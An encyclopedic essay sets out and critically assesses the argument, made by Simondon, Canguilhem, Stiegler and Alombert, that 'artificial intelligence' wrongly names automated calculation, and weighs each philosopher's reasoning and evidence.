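# The argument that "artificial intelligence" is a misnomer for automated calculation

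## What is the objection to the name, and where does it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual name for a branch of computing research that began in the mid-1950s, and for the programs and machines it has produced. Some philosophers, most of them French, think the name is a mistake. In their view, a computer is an automaton, a machine that carries out a fixed procedure by itself, and what it does is calculate. By calculation they mean transforming discrete symbols or numbers according to rules, which includes statistical work on very large bodies of data. Words like "intelligent", "learns", "decides" and "agent" come from descriptions of human life. They argue that people who apply these words to computers misdescribe the machines and overlook the firms that build and run them.

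Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), who wrote mainly about how humans depend on their techniques, gave the argument much of its current vocabulary. Anne Alombert, a philosopher at the University of Paris 8, has brought it to a wider public. Giuseppe Longo, a mathematician, came to it from computation theory and biology. Jean Lassègue is a philosopher of science who has written on Alan Turing.

In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, Alombert treats the name as one example of a general habit of attributing mental capacities to digital products, as in "smart" phones, "smart" cities, machine learning and conversational agents. Her main present-day example is the large language model, a program trained on text to assign probabilities to the next piece of text and to generate text from those probabilities. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. She thinks these programs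 matter, and places them in a long history of exteriorisation, which means putting a human capacity into an object outside the body, as writing does with memory. Stiegler regarded every such technique as a pharmakon, Plato's word for a drug that is both remedy and poison.

People who reject the name tend to make several claims at once, and each needs different evidence. One is that the name is false, because machines are not intelligent. Another is that it is meaningless, because the question of intelligence does not apply to machines. A third is that it is harmful, because it leads people to fear or admire a machine when they should be looking at its owners. The first two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the question does not apply, "no" is as confused an answer as "yes". The third is independent of both, since a false name can be harmless, as "guinea pig" is, and an accurate name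 can still draw attention to the wrong thing.

Alombert raises three objections within a few pages. She complains that the words give devices capacities traditionally reserved for persons, says that the debate about digital minds rests on a badly posed problem, and links the vocabulary to the interests of Californian industry. The critics do not all agree that the name is false. In a lecture that appeared online, Stiegler (2023) defines both natural and artificial intelligence as the accomplishment of a goal, and allows for intelligence that is not "noetic", his term for thought that can interpret and judge. This definition is too broad for him to simply declare that machines have no intelligence.

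Anyone who does declare it needs a definition of intelligence. Andler and Khamassi (2025), in *IA, quo vadis ?*, a survey by a philosopher of cognitive science and a cognitive scientist, point out that we have plenty of examples of intelligence but no agreed account of what it is. The examples are enough to report that a computer plays chess or plans a rubbish collection, but not to say which human tasks will stay out of a computer's reach. Andler and Khamassi raise the point against people who are sure that the field is closing in on its goal, but it applies equally to people who are sure that the field can never reach it.

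### A name that not all the founders liked

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) introduced the term "artificial intelligence", according to the Wikipedia article *Dartmouth workshop*. In it, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed that ten men spend two months working on the subject at Dartmouth the following summer.

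The four men based their plan on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Simulating intelligence is not obviously the same as having it, so a critic of the name could accept that sentence. But later, under the heading of self-improvement, they write about what "a truly intelligent machine" would do. They never said whether they wanted a machine that simulates intelligence or one that has it.

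The 1955 Dartmouth proposal also uses the critics' vocabulary. Its example of a general-purpose machine is an "automatic calculator", and one of its seven topics is the size of a calculation, meaning how to measure the efficiency of a method for solving a problem. Shannon and McCarthy were then editing a volume on "The Theory of Automata". They and their colleagues hoped to reproduce intelligence through calculation and saw no conflict between the words. A critic who says "it is only an automaton" therefore still has to show that an automaton cannot be intelligent.

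Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth with a working program that proved theorems in logic, and they disliked the new phrase "artificial intelligence". According to Vayre (2021), in *Intelligence artificielle*, a sociologist's history of the field up to about 1990, they preferred "complex information processing", and McCarthy persuaded his colleagues only gradually. Their name was drier, but their project was equally bold. Their program drew on Simon's theory of how people reason with limited means, and Andler and Khamassi count both men among the founders who wanted a computer system with intelligence in the full sense, so they were not early allies of the French critics.

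Seymour Papert, another pioneer, defended the name in the mid-1970s while admitting its faults. According to Socio-anthropologie's call for papers *AIntelligences*, he said that the name, however ill-chosen, was useful because it presents intelligence as something constructed and so makes people examine their idea of it. Computer scientists also continue to debate the name. In *Que faire de l'expression « intelligence artificielle » ?*, Fatès (2024) examines the field's key words, among them "learning", "decision", "bias" and "play", and asks whether "intelligence" is an abuse of language.

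People can have commercial motives for rejecting the name as well as for using it. Vayre cites Luc Julia, who ran a research centre for Samsung and published a book in 2019 arguing that artificial intelligence does not exist. Julia wanted to speak of "smart objects", and Vayre observes that Samsung had built its innovation strategy on connected devices. Inferring Julia's reasons from his employer proves little about him, but critics of the industry's vocabulary often make the same kind of inference.

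Much of the quarrel depends on what "AI" refers to. Andler and Khamassi separate three uses: the research programme and the institutions that support it; the systems it produces, now called "an AI" or "AIs"; and the property that researchers hope to give those systems. A programme can be named after a goal it has not reached, so someone who says she works in AI is not claiming that her software is intelligent. The objection applies when people use the name of the goal for the product. Someone who calls ChatGPT "an AI" talks as though it already had the property. Andler and Khamassi avoid this by calling the products "artificial intelligence systems" and reserving "artificial intelligence" for the property.

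They also distinguish two ways of understanding the goal, by comparison with chemistry. A synthetic substance has the same composition as the natural one and differs only in how it is made. An ersatz has some of the natural substance's useful properties but not its composition. If the goal is synthetic intelligence, saying that machines are not intelligent contradicts what researchers hope to achieve. If the goal is an ersatz, engineers want to get tasks done and solve problems by whatever method works, and the statement contradicts nothing they have claimed.

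According to Andler and Khamassi, researchers early on set aside everything that seemed to involve an inner life, including consciousness, understanding, emotion and the sense of being the author of one's acts. They thus gave up on synthesis. So researchers had themselves agreed to leave out much of what critics say machines lack. The disagreement has revived because the industry has returned to the larger ambition, now called artificial general intelligence.

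### Simondon on the robot as a myth

Alombert traces the objection to two French philosophers, Gilbert Simondon and Georges Canguilhem. According to *Dossier Simondon* (Crevoisier and Widmaier, 2023), Canguilhem supervised the thesis that Simondon defended and published in 1958 as *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques* ("On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects"). *El modo de existencia de los objetos técnicos* (Simondon, 2018) contains the book's full introduction in Spanish. *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon* (Alombert, 2024), a selection of extracts for a course, contains the central passage in French and some shorter texts from 1953.

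Simondon complains that educated people have made their culture into a defence against technique. In his view, they treat the machine as a xenophobe treats a foreigner, without noticing that it contains human gesture, fixed in working structures. They also contradict themselves, regarding machines as mere assemblies of matter with a use and no meaning, but also as robots with hostile intentions that are liable to rise up. So they talk of keeping machines in the service of man, as if enslaving them were sure to prevent a revolt.

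Admirers of the machine share the illusion. Simondon says that the man who wants to dominate others calls up the android machine and hands his humanity over to it. He dreams of a machine that thinks, then one that wills and lives, so that he can stay behind it, safe and free of any feeling of weakness. This imagined double of man has no inner life and is a pure myth. For Simondon, the robot "does not exist" and is no more a machine than a statue is a living being. A cultivated person would be embarrassed to talk about the figures in a painting as though they had a good or bad will, yet the same person talks about machines that threaten mankind as though they had a soul and a separate existence.

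The texts of 1953 define the terms more exactly. For Simondon, a robot is an imitation of man whose function is to imitate, and it requires a spectator for whom the illusion exists. His examples are the statues whose legs Daedalus freed and the statue of Memnon, which gave out sounds when the dawn sun struck it. An automaton needs no spectator. Its purpose is to carry out a task without a man directing it, and its methods may be quite unlike ours, as when a calculating machine works in binary. Later critics rely on this contrast when they ask for one word in place of the other, but it does not divide present-day products as neatly as they might wish. A program that writes letters in the first person, in the manner of a polite assistant, is both a robot and an automaton in the 1953 sense, because it puts on an imitation for a reader and also carries out tasks by methods of its own.

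Simondon's 1958 book poses another difficulty for the critics' preferred word. It calls automatism a rather low degree of technical perfection, because making a machine fully automatic means sacrificing many of its possible uses. Better machines keep a margin of indeterminacy that makes them sensitive to outside information, and they need people as an orchestra needs a conductor. Simondon writes that modern calculators "are not pure automata", since beyond automatic addition they have vast possibilities for switching circuits. The text is against the critics on this point, but they could make their own defence of the word. In Simondon's account, the programmer codes the machine's operation by narrowing its margin of indeterminacy, so a computer running a given program is carrying out a procedure that someone has settled.

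In the introduction, Simondon states without argument that machines have no interior. He gives an argument in his supplementary notes on individuation, which Alombert includes among her extracts. A self-regulating machine works by feedback. A signal of the gap between goal and result goes back to the controls, which reduce the gap. A machine that can also adjust its own mechanisms adapts better, but always towards an end that its builders chose. Its behaviour grows more stereotyped, and Simondon calls this training (*dressage*), as opposed to learning. A living individual is capable of what he calls conversion: when it meets information that does not fit its present structure, it rebuilds itself and changes its ends. He concludes that an ignorant slave has a degree of reality that the best calculating machine lacks, because the slave can revolt, while the machine can only malfunction.

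This describes the feedback machines of the 1950s, but Simondon applies it to all machines without justifying the generalization. He writes that an automaton never incorporates the information it acquires into its structure. That claim is at least harder to defend for neural networks, which change their numerical parameters in response to data during training, although engineers still choose the measure of success beforehand. Simondon mainly objects to attributing a soul, a will and hostile feelings to machines, so someone could accept the whole robot passage and still call a chess program intelligent. The passage also does not show that machines are safe, since a thing without intentions can injure people. Alombert herself says that neither Simondon nor Canguilhem gives grounds for denying the dangers of digital technology.

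It is also unclear how far Simondon can serve as an authority here. *Penser le « numérique » avec Gilbert Simondon* (Alioui, 2025), a doctoral thesis, seeks to explain why a philosopher so occupied with technique took no interest in computers and software, apart from remarks like the one on calculators. Alioui confirms that Simondon rejected the myth of the robot and the praise of automation together, but found almost nothing in his work on calculation as the manipulation of signs, which is what the present critics most need. Half of Simondon's reproach is also directed at people who see only matter and usefulness in a machine, and it may apply to a writer who dismisses a computer as a mere calculator.

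### Canguilhem on models that became advertisements

Canguilhem (1980), a historian and philosopher of medicine and biology, approaches computers through the history of brain science in *The brain and thought*, a lecture at the Sorbonne. He begins by saying that more and more powers, including IBM, take an interest in our capacity to think. His historical case is phrenology, the nineteenth-century doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals a person's faculties. Its promoters moved very quickly from supposed knowledge of the brain to practical services such as aptitude tests and personnel selection. Canguilhem wants his audience to expect the same haste elsewhere.

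Canguilhem then describes how the comparison of brain and computer arose. Engineers built the computer, he says, while trying to mimic properties physiologists had already found in the brain, such as receiving and switching signals and recording operations. Scientists next used the computer as a model of the brain, and refined their knowledge by studying the model as if it were the brain itself. Canguilhem calls this a general strategy of modern science and does not condemn it. He even finds the comparison justified to the extent that thinking consists of logical operations and calculation, and remarks that "reason" comes from a Latin verb for calculating.

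He objects to what happened when computers became an industry. Expressions like "conscious machine", "artificial brain" and "artificial intelligence" join incompatible terms, and he asks why they have spread. Scientists coined them as part of the legitimate use of heuristic models, which help researchers look for something. Others later transplanted them (*repiquer*, in the French that Alombert quotes) into advertising commonplaces. He imagines advertisers asking how we could object to a computer in the house, since we all have one inside us. A model for research thus became a machine of ideological propaganda, meant to disarm opposition to the automatic regulation of social relations and "to conceal the presence of decision-makers behind the anonymity ...".

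Alombert quotes Canguilhem only on the purpose of concealment, and she writes that he says nothing different from Simondon. The two overlap, since Simondon also places a would-be master behind the android. But Simondon blames a culture that does not understand machines and proposes teaching children about feedback, just as they are taught theorems, while Canguilhem blames parties with something to sell or hide. If Canguilhem is right, engineering lessons will not be enough, because the sellers may already understand the machine.

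He gives very little evidence for this part of the lecture. He cites no advertisement and no concealed decision, and he introduces his explanation with "no doubt". From the start, "artificial intelligence" was in the title of a research proposal for which McCarthy was seeking money, and Vayre argues that an economic practice full of promises accompanied the science from its beginnings. This history makes the lecturer's suspicion of a financial motive more plausible, but it undermines his story that salesmen later spoiled an innocent scientific metaphor.

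People can use a wrong expression without believing it. Canguilhem's own example, later in the lecture, is that Copernicus and Galileo could tell their gardener or valet that the sun rises without thinking that it does. The charge of harm needs evidence that "artificial intelligence" affects the people who hear it differently from "the sun rises", and he offers none.

Canguilhem argues separately that the name is false because computers cannot invent. In his view, a computer can follow instructions to calculate a rocket's path, but it cannot invent a theorem or formulate the law of gravitation. An inventor has to be aware of a gap in what is known and risk being wrong. Canguilhem retells Henri Poincaré's account of stepping onto a bus at Coutances, after long and fruitless work on what he called Fuchsian functions, and realizing that the transformations he had used were those of non-Euclidean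 geometry. Canguilhem says we can imagine a machine that cries "eureka" when it solves a problem whose data someone supplied in advance, but not one that has an idea like Poincaré's.

Canguilhem asks whether ideas will ever come to logical automata as they came to Poincaré, and answers with two quotations. The poet Paul Valéry wrote that mad research can lead to unforeseen discoveries, and the mathematician René Thom wrote that the human brain is still irreplaceable in this work "and will remain so for a long time". Thom's forecast leaves open that the brain may eventually be replaceable. If the claim about invention is a limit on what machines can produce, it can be tested against what later machines produce. To set a limit on how they produce it, Canguilhem would need to identify something that happened in Poincaré's head and could not have been calculation. He comes closest when he says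 that meaning is a relation *to* something, and that machines only produce relations *between* the data we give them. He describes this difference well but does not show that no machine could produce meaning in his sense.

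## Why does Stiegler say that human intelligence is artificial, yet call computers automata?

Stiegler's definition of intelligence as the accomplishment of a goal comes from *Artificial Stupidity and Artificial Intelligence in the Anthropocene*, a lecture he gave in Shanghai in November 2018. Stiegler (2018) opens it with the postulate that "all noetic intelligence is artificial", which seems at odds with criticizing the name "artificial intelligence". Canguilhem had looked in Poincaré's mind for something that no machine could have. On Stiegler's view, much of what made Poincaré a mathematician was outside his head, in notation, books and the work of other mathematicians. Stiegler died before ChatGPT appeared, and the systems he discusses are mostly search engines, social networks, trading software and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

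Stiegler reasons that if noetic intelligence is artificial, there is also intelligence that is not noetic. The inference is loose, but he has examples. Marcel Détienne and Jean-Pierre Vernant, historians of ancient Greece, wrote about *metis*, the Greek word for cunning. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in *Wired* in 2017 that every living species is intelligent in its own way. An organism can reach a goal without picturing it, as a tick does when a stimulus sets off its response. Noetic intelligence can also take a thing "as such", a phrase Stiegler borrows from Martin Heidegger. This roughly means considering what the thing is, instead of only reacting to it.

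Kelly argued against the idea of a superhuman machine. People who expect one, he wrote, put intelligence on a single scale, with small animals at the bottom and geniuses near the top. He preferred to picture a disk on which all living species lie equally far from the origin of life, so that cockroaches are as highly evolved as humans. Stiegler agrees that intelligence is not one quantity, but he objects that Kelly treats a squirrel's memory for thousands of acorns, a calculator's arithmetic and Google's memory all as modes of cognition. To Stiegler these are only functions, while knowing and judging are faculties, which he holds are social as well as psychological. A geometer, for example, can leave a proof for others to check and extend, but a squirrel's knowledge of its acorns is lost when it dies.

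Stiegler never says plainly how this applies to computers. He prefers "organic" and "organological" to "natural" and "artificial", and uses "organological" for life that depends on organs made outside the body. A calculating machine is one of these organs, like a flint or a telescope, so asking whether it is intelligent by itself would be like asking whether a notebook is.

### Memory outside the head

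The postulate depends on a theory of memory that Stiegler built on the work of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Husserl distinguished two ways of retaining the past. Primary retention is holding on to the beginning of a sentence as you hear its end, and secondary retention is recalling the sentence the next day. Stiegler added tertiary retention, which is a trace in an object, such as a page of notes or a recording.

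The three affect one another. In *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019*, Stiegler (2020) uses his own audience as the example. Each listener hears a different lecture because each has different memories, which guide what they retain. Anyone who took notes can reread them a week later and understand them differently. Writing also fixes an argument exactly, so other people can go through it step by step. Following Husserl, Stiegler thinks Greek geometry needed this.

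His best evidence is reading. He cites Maryanne Wolf, who writes about the reading brain and argues that nobody is born to read and that learning to do so recodes functions the brain already had. Stiegler then extends the claim to speech, disagreeing with Nicholas Carr, a critic of the internet who holds that writing is a technology but that language is native to our species. Stiegler quotes the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who counted language, number systems, maps and algebra as "psychological tools", social formations that people use to direct their own minds.

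The argument that human intelligence is artificial is good for reading and algebra but weaker for speech. Stiegler accepts that the brain could communicate and categorize before language existed. He also broadens the meaning of "artificial", which makes his conclusion easier to reach. If the word covers whatever a child learns from other people, few will deny that human thought is artificial, but this is a weaker claim than his postulate first seemed to be.

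Stiegler therefore accepts the word "artificial" in "artificial intelligence" and denies only that calculation by itself is noetic. Readers who know his vocabulary through Alombert's attack on the name can easily miss this. He describes today's systems as continuing a process that runs from cave painting through writing and Leibniz's calculating machines. He also doesn't mind that machines outdo us, since a bow or a car would be pointless if it were slower than a person.

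The drawback of artifice is what Stiegler calls artificial stupidity. In his view, natural intelligence cannot be stupid but can only fail, which in the end means dying. People whose intelligence depends on artefacts can go on living while those artefacts make them worse at thinking. His examples range from information overload to music software. Software from IRCAM, the music research institute in Paris, produced the Queen of the Night's aria from *The Magic Flute* with every note exactly right, and he reports that the result was unbearable.

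### Understanding without reason

The next step in Stiegler's argument draws on Immanuel Kant's distinction between the understanding and reason. In Stiegler's version, the understanding analyses experience by breaking it up and sorting it under categories, while reason synthesizes, interprets and decides. He thinks that engineers have automated the understanding but not reason.

They could do so because of a much older process he calls grammatisation, which breaks something continuous into separate units that people can store and repeat. An alphabet does this to speech, a machine tool does it to a worker's gestures, and digital networks do it to nearly everything people do online. Once behaviour is recorded as separate traces, a program can compare and sort them without anyone's help. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler describes the computer as above all an organ of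 automated categorization, which makes new traces out of old ones. In the Shanghai lecture, he calls algorithms a hypertrophy of the understanding, an organ that has grown out of proportion to the rest.

Stiegler's division of labour is tidier than Kant's. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, the understanding combines what the senses supply as well as taking things apart. Stiegler knows this, since in the Nanjing lectures he mentions Kant's three syntheses of the imagination and says that the concepts of the understanding format what intuition receives. He says openly that he is revising Kant, which is reasonable, but it means that he cannot rely on Kant's authority to settle which mental operations a machine can take over.

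Stiegler argues that networks bypass reason rather than automate it. Digital signals travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, some four million times faster than nerve impulses, so an automated system has categorized a situation and set off a response before anyone can deliberate. This comparison shows less than he thinks, because a bank can compute a result in a thousandth of a second and wait a week before acting on it. If it does not wait, somebody has decided that waiting costs too much, and signal speed does not explain that decision.

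The bypassing matters to Stiegler because he thinks people lose knowledge they no longer exercise. He calls this loss proletarianisation, a term he borrows from Karl Marx, and divides its history into three stages. In the nineteenth century, workers lost their skills to machines. In the twentieth, broadcasting and marketing took over consumers' knowledge of how to live. In the twenty-first, automated analysis threatens theoretical knowledge. Nony (2024) applies this diagnosis to current AI in *Proletarianization of the Mind*. In the introduction to *Automatic Society*, quoted in an essay at Thought Leader, Stiegler describes our time as one in which "calculation prevails over every other criteria of decision-making".

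For the third stage, Stiegler relies heavily on *The End of Theory*, a 2008 *Wired* article in which Chris Anderson claimed that very large data sets make scientific method obsolete. Yet Stiegler tells his Nanjing audience that the article contains fundamental errors. If Anderson was wrong, scientists still need theories, and the article shows only that some people would like to do without them. A note to the neganthropology essay gives a better example. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, had to answer for the failure of the financial system. As Stiegler reads his defence, Greenspan argued that nobody can theorize in an automated financial economy, so he had no responsibility to act. Greenspan was in charge of a system and treated calculation as a substitute for judgement, but one official's excuse is weak evidence for a theory about a whole century.

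By 2018 Stiegler was applying this argument to "reticulated", or networked, artificial intelligence, which he says is not what the founders at Dartmouth had in mind. Reticulated AI is a system of connected people, data centres and statistical programs, including deep learning. The programs process the traces people leave and send back results fast enough to affect what those people do next. Stiegler compares the traces to the pheromones ants use to steer one another, and recalls that the mathematician Norbert Wiener feared a "fascist ant-state".

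Crogan (2022), in *Dis-automation*, a sympathetic account by a media scholar who knew Stiegler, explains the user's role. In *Automatic Society*, Stiegler describes the "functional integration" of consumers into the economic system, in which programs use statistics about users to predict what they will do, and firms use the predictions to steer them. He drew on Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns, who had named this kind of rule "algorithmic governmentality". Crogan (2019), in *Bernard Stiegler on Algorithmic Governmentality*, defends the relevance of Stiegler's version to online media. Because users are part of this system, Stiegler's complaint does not depend on whether any single program in it is intelligent, since a network of very clever programs could bypass deliberation just as effectively as a network of dull ones.

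### Interrupting a rule

Stiegler uses "dis-automatisation" to mean interrupting an automatism and doing something it did not provide for. Reason does this, but cannot when it is bypassed. The brain is the organ that acquires automatisms, and Stiegler does not want to eliminate them, because he thinks people become autonomous only by first acquiring a great many, as they do when they learn to read. The law, one of his examples, applies automatically to everybody, but a judge or jury has to interpret it, and over time their interpretations change what it requires.

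In a hypothetical example, a bank runs a program on its records of past loans, in which people with employment gaps defaulted more often than others. The program gives a new applicant a 12 per cent probability of default, and the bank's software refuses anyone above 10 per cent. The payslips and account records are tertiary retentions. The program performs the function of the understanding by placing the applicant in categories and comparing her with others in them, but nobody asks whether those categories suit her.

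The borrower spent the gap in her employment nursing her mother. A loan officer who hears this may take it as a sign that she is reliable and lend her the money. If the officer then persuades the bank to stop counting care as unemployment, programmers can build the changed category into the software. This is dis-automatisation in the full sense, because the officer has interrupted a rule and the bank has a better automatism as a result. But if the bank has dismissed its loan officers, or if they have only read scores aloud to customers for ten years, nobody there can judge a borrower any more. Stiegler calls this loss of knowledge proletarianisation.

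The example is a problem for Stiegler if the program has better data. It might then detect that people who stopped work to care for a relative repay as well as anyone, and split the category without help. Stiegler would presumably reply, following Simondon, that the program still serves the aim the bank gave it, predicting default, while the officer can ask what lending is for. But an officer who corrects a category so that the bank makes fewer bad loans is also serving the bank's aim. Very little that people do at work counts as thinking unless her correction does, and if it does, it is hard to deny on this ground that a program making the same correction is thinking too.

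Stiegler could accept the first alternative more easily than most philosophers, because he thinks that human beings are noetic only intermittently and act from habit most of the time. But he then needs to explain why people can sometimes get beyond their automatisms and machines never can.

### From "calculation does not interpret" to "machines cannot think"

The neganthropology essay comes closest to giving one. Stiegler writes that to interpret is to decide between possibilities that recorded traces open up. The traces cannot decide, however automated they are, because "to choose means, precisely, to disautomatize". He later adds that people can never delegate the invention of new categories to systems, because it is a matter of interpretation.

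This is close to a definition. If choosing means breaking out of an automatism, then something that only ever runs automatisms does not choose. The dispute is over whether a computer can only run automatisms and whether a brain does anything else, and the definition doesn't settle either question.

Stiegler's idea of a bifurcation, a change of course that a system could not have calculated for itself, is the beginning of a real argument. He says the potentials behind such changes are incalculable because they alter the rules of calculation. AlphaGo, for example, can look for a better move in Go, but it does not propose a better game to play. A program that follows fixed rules cannot arrive at a result those rules exclude.

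However, programmers can also write rules for revising rules, as the loan program shows. Stiegler would have to say that such revision is only more calculation, one level up. That may be right, but then human changes of mind could work the same way, following higher rules that are built into the brain and unknown to the person. To rule this out, he would need to show that something in human judgement follows no rule at any level, instead of repeating the claim that it exceeds calculation.

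Elsewhere in the Nanjing lectures, Stiegler writes that the circuits connecting people may make brains work like machines, but can never make machines work like brains. The reasons he gives there concern society more than computation. In his account, autonomy arises in the circuits of language and education that link brains, rather than inside a brain, and a brain that has had no part in these circuits is incomplete. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers could make a thinker by copying the wiring of a brain. But it does not rule out a machine that takes part in the circuits, and Stiegler can hardly say that only brains belong in them, since he has argued that artefacts were there from the start.

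Stiegler also doesn't base the distinction between people and machines on biological tissue alone. Kelly suggests that the only way to get very human-like thought is to run the computation on very human-like wet tissue. Stiegler replies that what matters about human tissue is its relation to death, which is found not only in the body but also in what the dead have left behind, for instance in the library of Trinity College, Dublin.

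For Stiegler, the difference may lie in death and desire. According to Crogan, he understood reason as the most elevated form of desire, the motive for doing anything at all. The Nanjing lectures introduce the word "idiotext" for a living system that interprets what happens to it and knows that it will die. For such a system, news of a father's death is an event that changes it, not merely information. Daniel Ross, Stiegler's main English translator, takes up this idea in *Too Soon / Too Late* (2024), which offers three philosophical viewpoints on ChatGPT. He distinguishes the recursions of AI, in which a procedure takes its own results as input, from the recurrences of the idiotext, which involve desire.

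On this reading, a computer does not think because it wants nothing and has nothing to lose. This claim is clearer and more plausible than the one about calculation, but it means that "automaton that calculates" does not identify what a computer lacks, since a being that calculated and also cared about the outcome would count as thinking. Anyone who holds this view still has to show that thinking requires desire and mortality, which is not obvious for a proof in geometry, and that no artefact could have either.

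Stiegler argues that calculation alone does not interpret, and he assumes that computers will only ever calculate. Early cognitive science held that machines would duplicate and eventually replace the brain's intellectual functions. He dismisses this as a political programme to replace deciding with calculating, but the prediction could be true even if he is right about the motive. He was also less sure than the slogans suggest. In 2016 he told his students in Nanjing that each new technique had provoked new knowledge, that artificial intelligence seemed to be "some kind of a limit" to this, and that he did not know what kind.

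### How certain is the loss?

Moore's *Crediting Stiegler* reports a criticism of Stiegler's tone from the opening essays of a special journal issue on his work. According to these essays, the further he took his analysis of social collapse, the more he risked losing the rigour of his early writing. They also find him dogmatically certain, even though he accused computational capitalism of chasing certainty. Moore thinks this inconsistency is only apparent and that one can make better sense of it.

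The critics' objection is understandable. In his first Nanjing lecture, Stiegler says that the present age, which he dates from the industrial revolution, "necessarily leads to the destruction of all kinds of life". Two lectures later he says that techniques condition thought without determining it, and always leave open possibilities from the worst to the best. The two statements are compatible if the first means that destruction is certain only if nothing changes. Another text supports this reading, since Stiegler says there that we either continue towards "a generalized form of automatic piloting" or lead ourselves out of two and a half centuries of proletarianisation. He still needs to give evidence of how far the loss of knowledge has gone.

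He would have trouble collecting it because of the measure he chose. In physics, entropy rises as energy disperses and differences even out, and living things delay this locally. Stiegler thinks knowledge does something similar for societies, and he wants to judge every technique by whether it adds to diversity and organization or reduces them. But he concedes that this measure always depends on an observer, and that the same change can look like a loss to one observer and a gain to another. The bank's managers and its former loan officers could both apply his criterion to the scoring program and reach opposite conclusions.

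Stiegler's practical proposals are more modest than his diagnosis, and none of them requires fewer computers. In Plaine Commune, a district in the northern suburbs of Paris, he and his colleagues were developing a ten-year experiment towards an income that people would receive for increasing their capabilities, on condition that they used them for something socially useful. They took the idea from the French scheme that supports performing artists between jobs. Crogan also looks to artists, and works on *I am Echoborg*, a participatory theatre show in which members of the public discuss the future of AI and humanity with a chatbot.

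Stiegler's favourite example of automation put to good use was Wikipedia. While preparing a lecture on automatisms, he was struck by how much the encyclopedia relies on bots, programs that do repetitive jobs such as formatting what contributors write. Wikipedia needs the bots to work properly, but they would be useless without the people who correct the entries, and he thought at least some of those people learn something by doing it.

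## What is Anne Alombert's case against the words?

Alombert shares most of Stiegler's premises and applies them to products he never saw. According to her list of publications, she was writing about "computational automata" and "artificial stupidity" by April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. From 2021 to 2025 she sat on the Conseil national du numérique, a French advisory council on digital policy, and her texts often end with proposals for regulators. She explains her choice of words at length in *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), a conversation with Henri Verdier and the entrepreneur and essayist Philippe Lemoine.

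Lemoine asks Alombert why she called her latest book *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On Artificial Stupidity"). She replies that she did not mean that AI systems are stupid. She says asking whether an algorithmic system is stupid or intelligent is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing.

In Alombert's view, people who call ChatGPT brilliant and people who call it dim make the same kind of error, which philosophers call a category mistake. It is like saying that a chair is sitting. Sitting is a posture, and only a body that can change its posture has one, so nobody can correct the statement by looking at the chair more closely.

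The analogy makes her position clear but gives no reason to accept it. Everyone knows why a chair cannot sit, but to show that a program cannot be intelligent or stupid, Alombert has to say what a thing needs before those words apply to it, such as a body or the ability to interpret. People can then ask whether a given machine has it, which restarts the argument she wanted to dismiss.

The word "stand" also has an ordinary sense that applies to chairs. People have stretched the word to cover furniture, so they can answer the question of whether a chair is still standing. Anyone who calls a program intelligent because it plays good chess has stretched a word too. Alombert needs to show that this use misleads people, and she tries to do so in her other arguments.

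### People compared with programs

One of Alombert's arguments is that "artificial intelligence" suggests a false comparison. She says the phrase implies that human and machine intelligence are separate and in a sort of competition. Like Stiegler, she holds that human intelligence has always been artificial, "from cut flints to ChatGPT", so there is no purely human side to compare. She would rather study how techniques affect the people who use them.

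In a talk at the Collège de France, Alombert therefore proposed treating AI as an "intellectual technology", a term she takes from the anthropologist Jack Goody, who applied it to writing. Writing gave rise to a "graphic reason", a way of thinking that depends on marks on a page. She fears that generative AI will lead to a "computational unreason", in which people let probability calculations replace interpretation.

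This gives a reason for the chair analogy. If intelligence belongs to people working with techniques, it is a mistake to look for it in the program alone. But a person without techniques is also only part of the arrangement, and Alombert still says that it is people who interpret and decide. To treat the person and the program differently, she has to compare them, as she does when she says that people can break with their automatisms and that nobody can automate interpretation. Her real objection is to ranking people and programs on one scale, as though they were doing the same thing.

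She also argues that describing machines as minds goes with describing people as machines. She thinks the comparison usually depends on seeing humans as systems that take in data, calculate and produce behaviour. People who accept this view will find it hard to say why a machine should not replace them. She suspects that wanting machines to be as intelligent as humans may also mean wanting humans to be as obedient as computers.

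Alombert gives two practical examples. People who think of robots as persons will want to give them rights, when they should be protecting workers who lose their jobs. People who think AI "learns" from digitized works will want to let it go on learning, when they should be paying the works' creators.

The example of learning is persuasive because the choice of verb can affect an argument about who should be paid. A student may read novels and write in a similar style without owing the novelists anything, and a company whose program "learns" from novels can ask for the same freedom. The comparison seems weaker if the company is described as copying the novels and running calculations on them. That description doesn't settle who should pay, since a legislature could permit the copying anyway, but it makes it easier to ask the company for a justification.

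The two descriptions need not go together, though. Factory managers timed and standardized their workers' movements long before anyone called a computer intelligent. Someone who falls in love with a chatbot probably doesn't think of herself as a data-processing device. Describing people more accurately would not protect their jobs either. Alombert repeats Simondon's point that a calculator does not calculate as we do, but employers who replaced clerks with calculators wanted correct sums, however the machine produced them.

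Alombert has better evidence that software can make people more predictable. When a phone suggests the end of a message and the sender accepts it, the prediction comes true because the software made it. If many people accept such suggestions, they may start to write alike. She also wants teachers to assess what is singular in a student's work and what students achieve together, because standard exercises encourage students to hand the task to a machine. People could plausibly become more like automata in these ways, but this would be just as likely if everyone called the software a digital automaton.

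### Who disappears behind the name?

Canguilhem accused the sellers of computers of hiding decision-makers behind the machine, and Alombert is more specific about what people overlook. According to the unsigned notice for Alombert's talk *La bêtise artificielle* (2025) at the philosophy festival Citéphilo, the term "AI" prevents us from thinking by letting us imagine thinking machines, and it conceals the ideology of the firms that have taken over the technology, their physical infrastructure, their business models and the political consequences.

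In her February 2025 essay, Alombert associates the vocabulary with Raymond Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google. Kurzweil has published books on "intelligent" and "spiritual" machines since 1990 and expects a "technological singularity", when an artificial superintelligence will surpass human abilities. His career is evidence that someone in the industry likes these words, but not that customers who hear them forget about Google.

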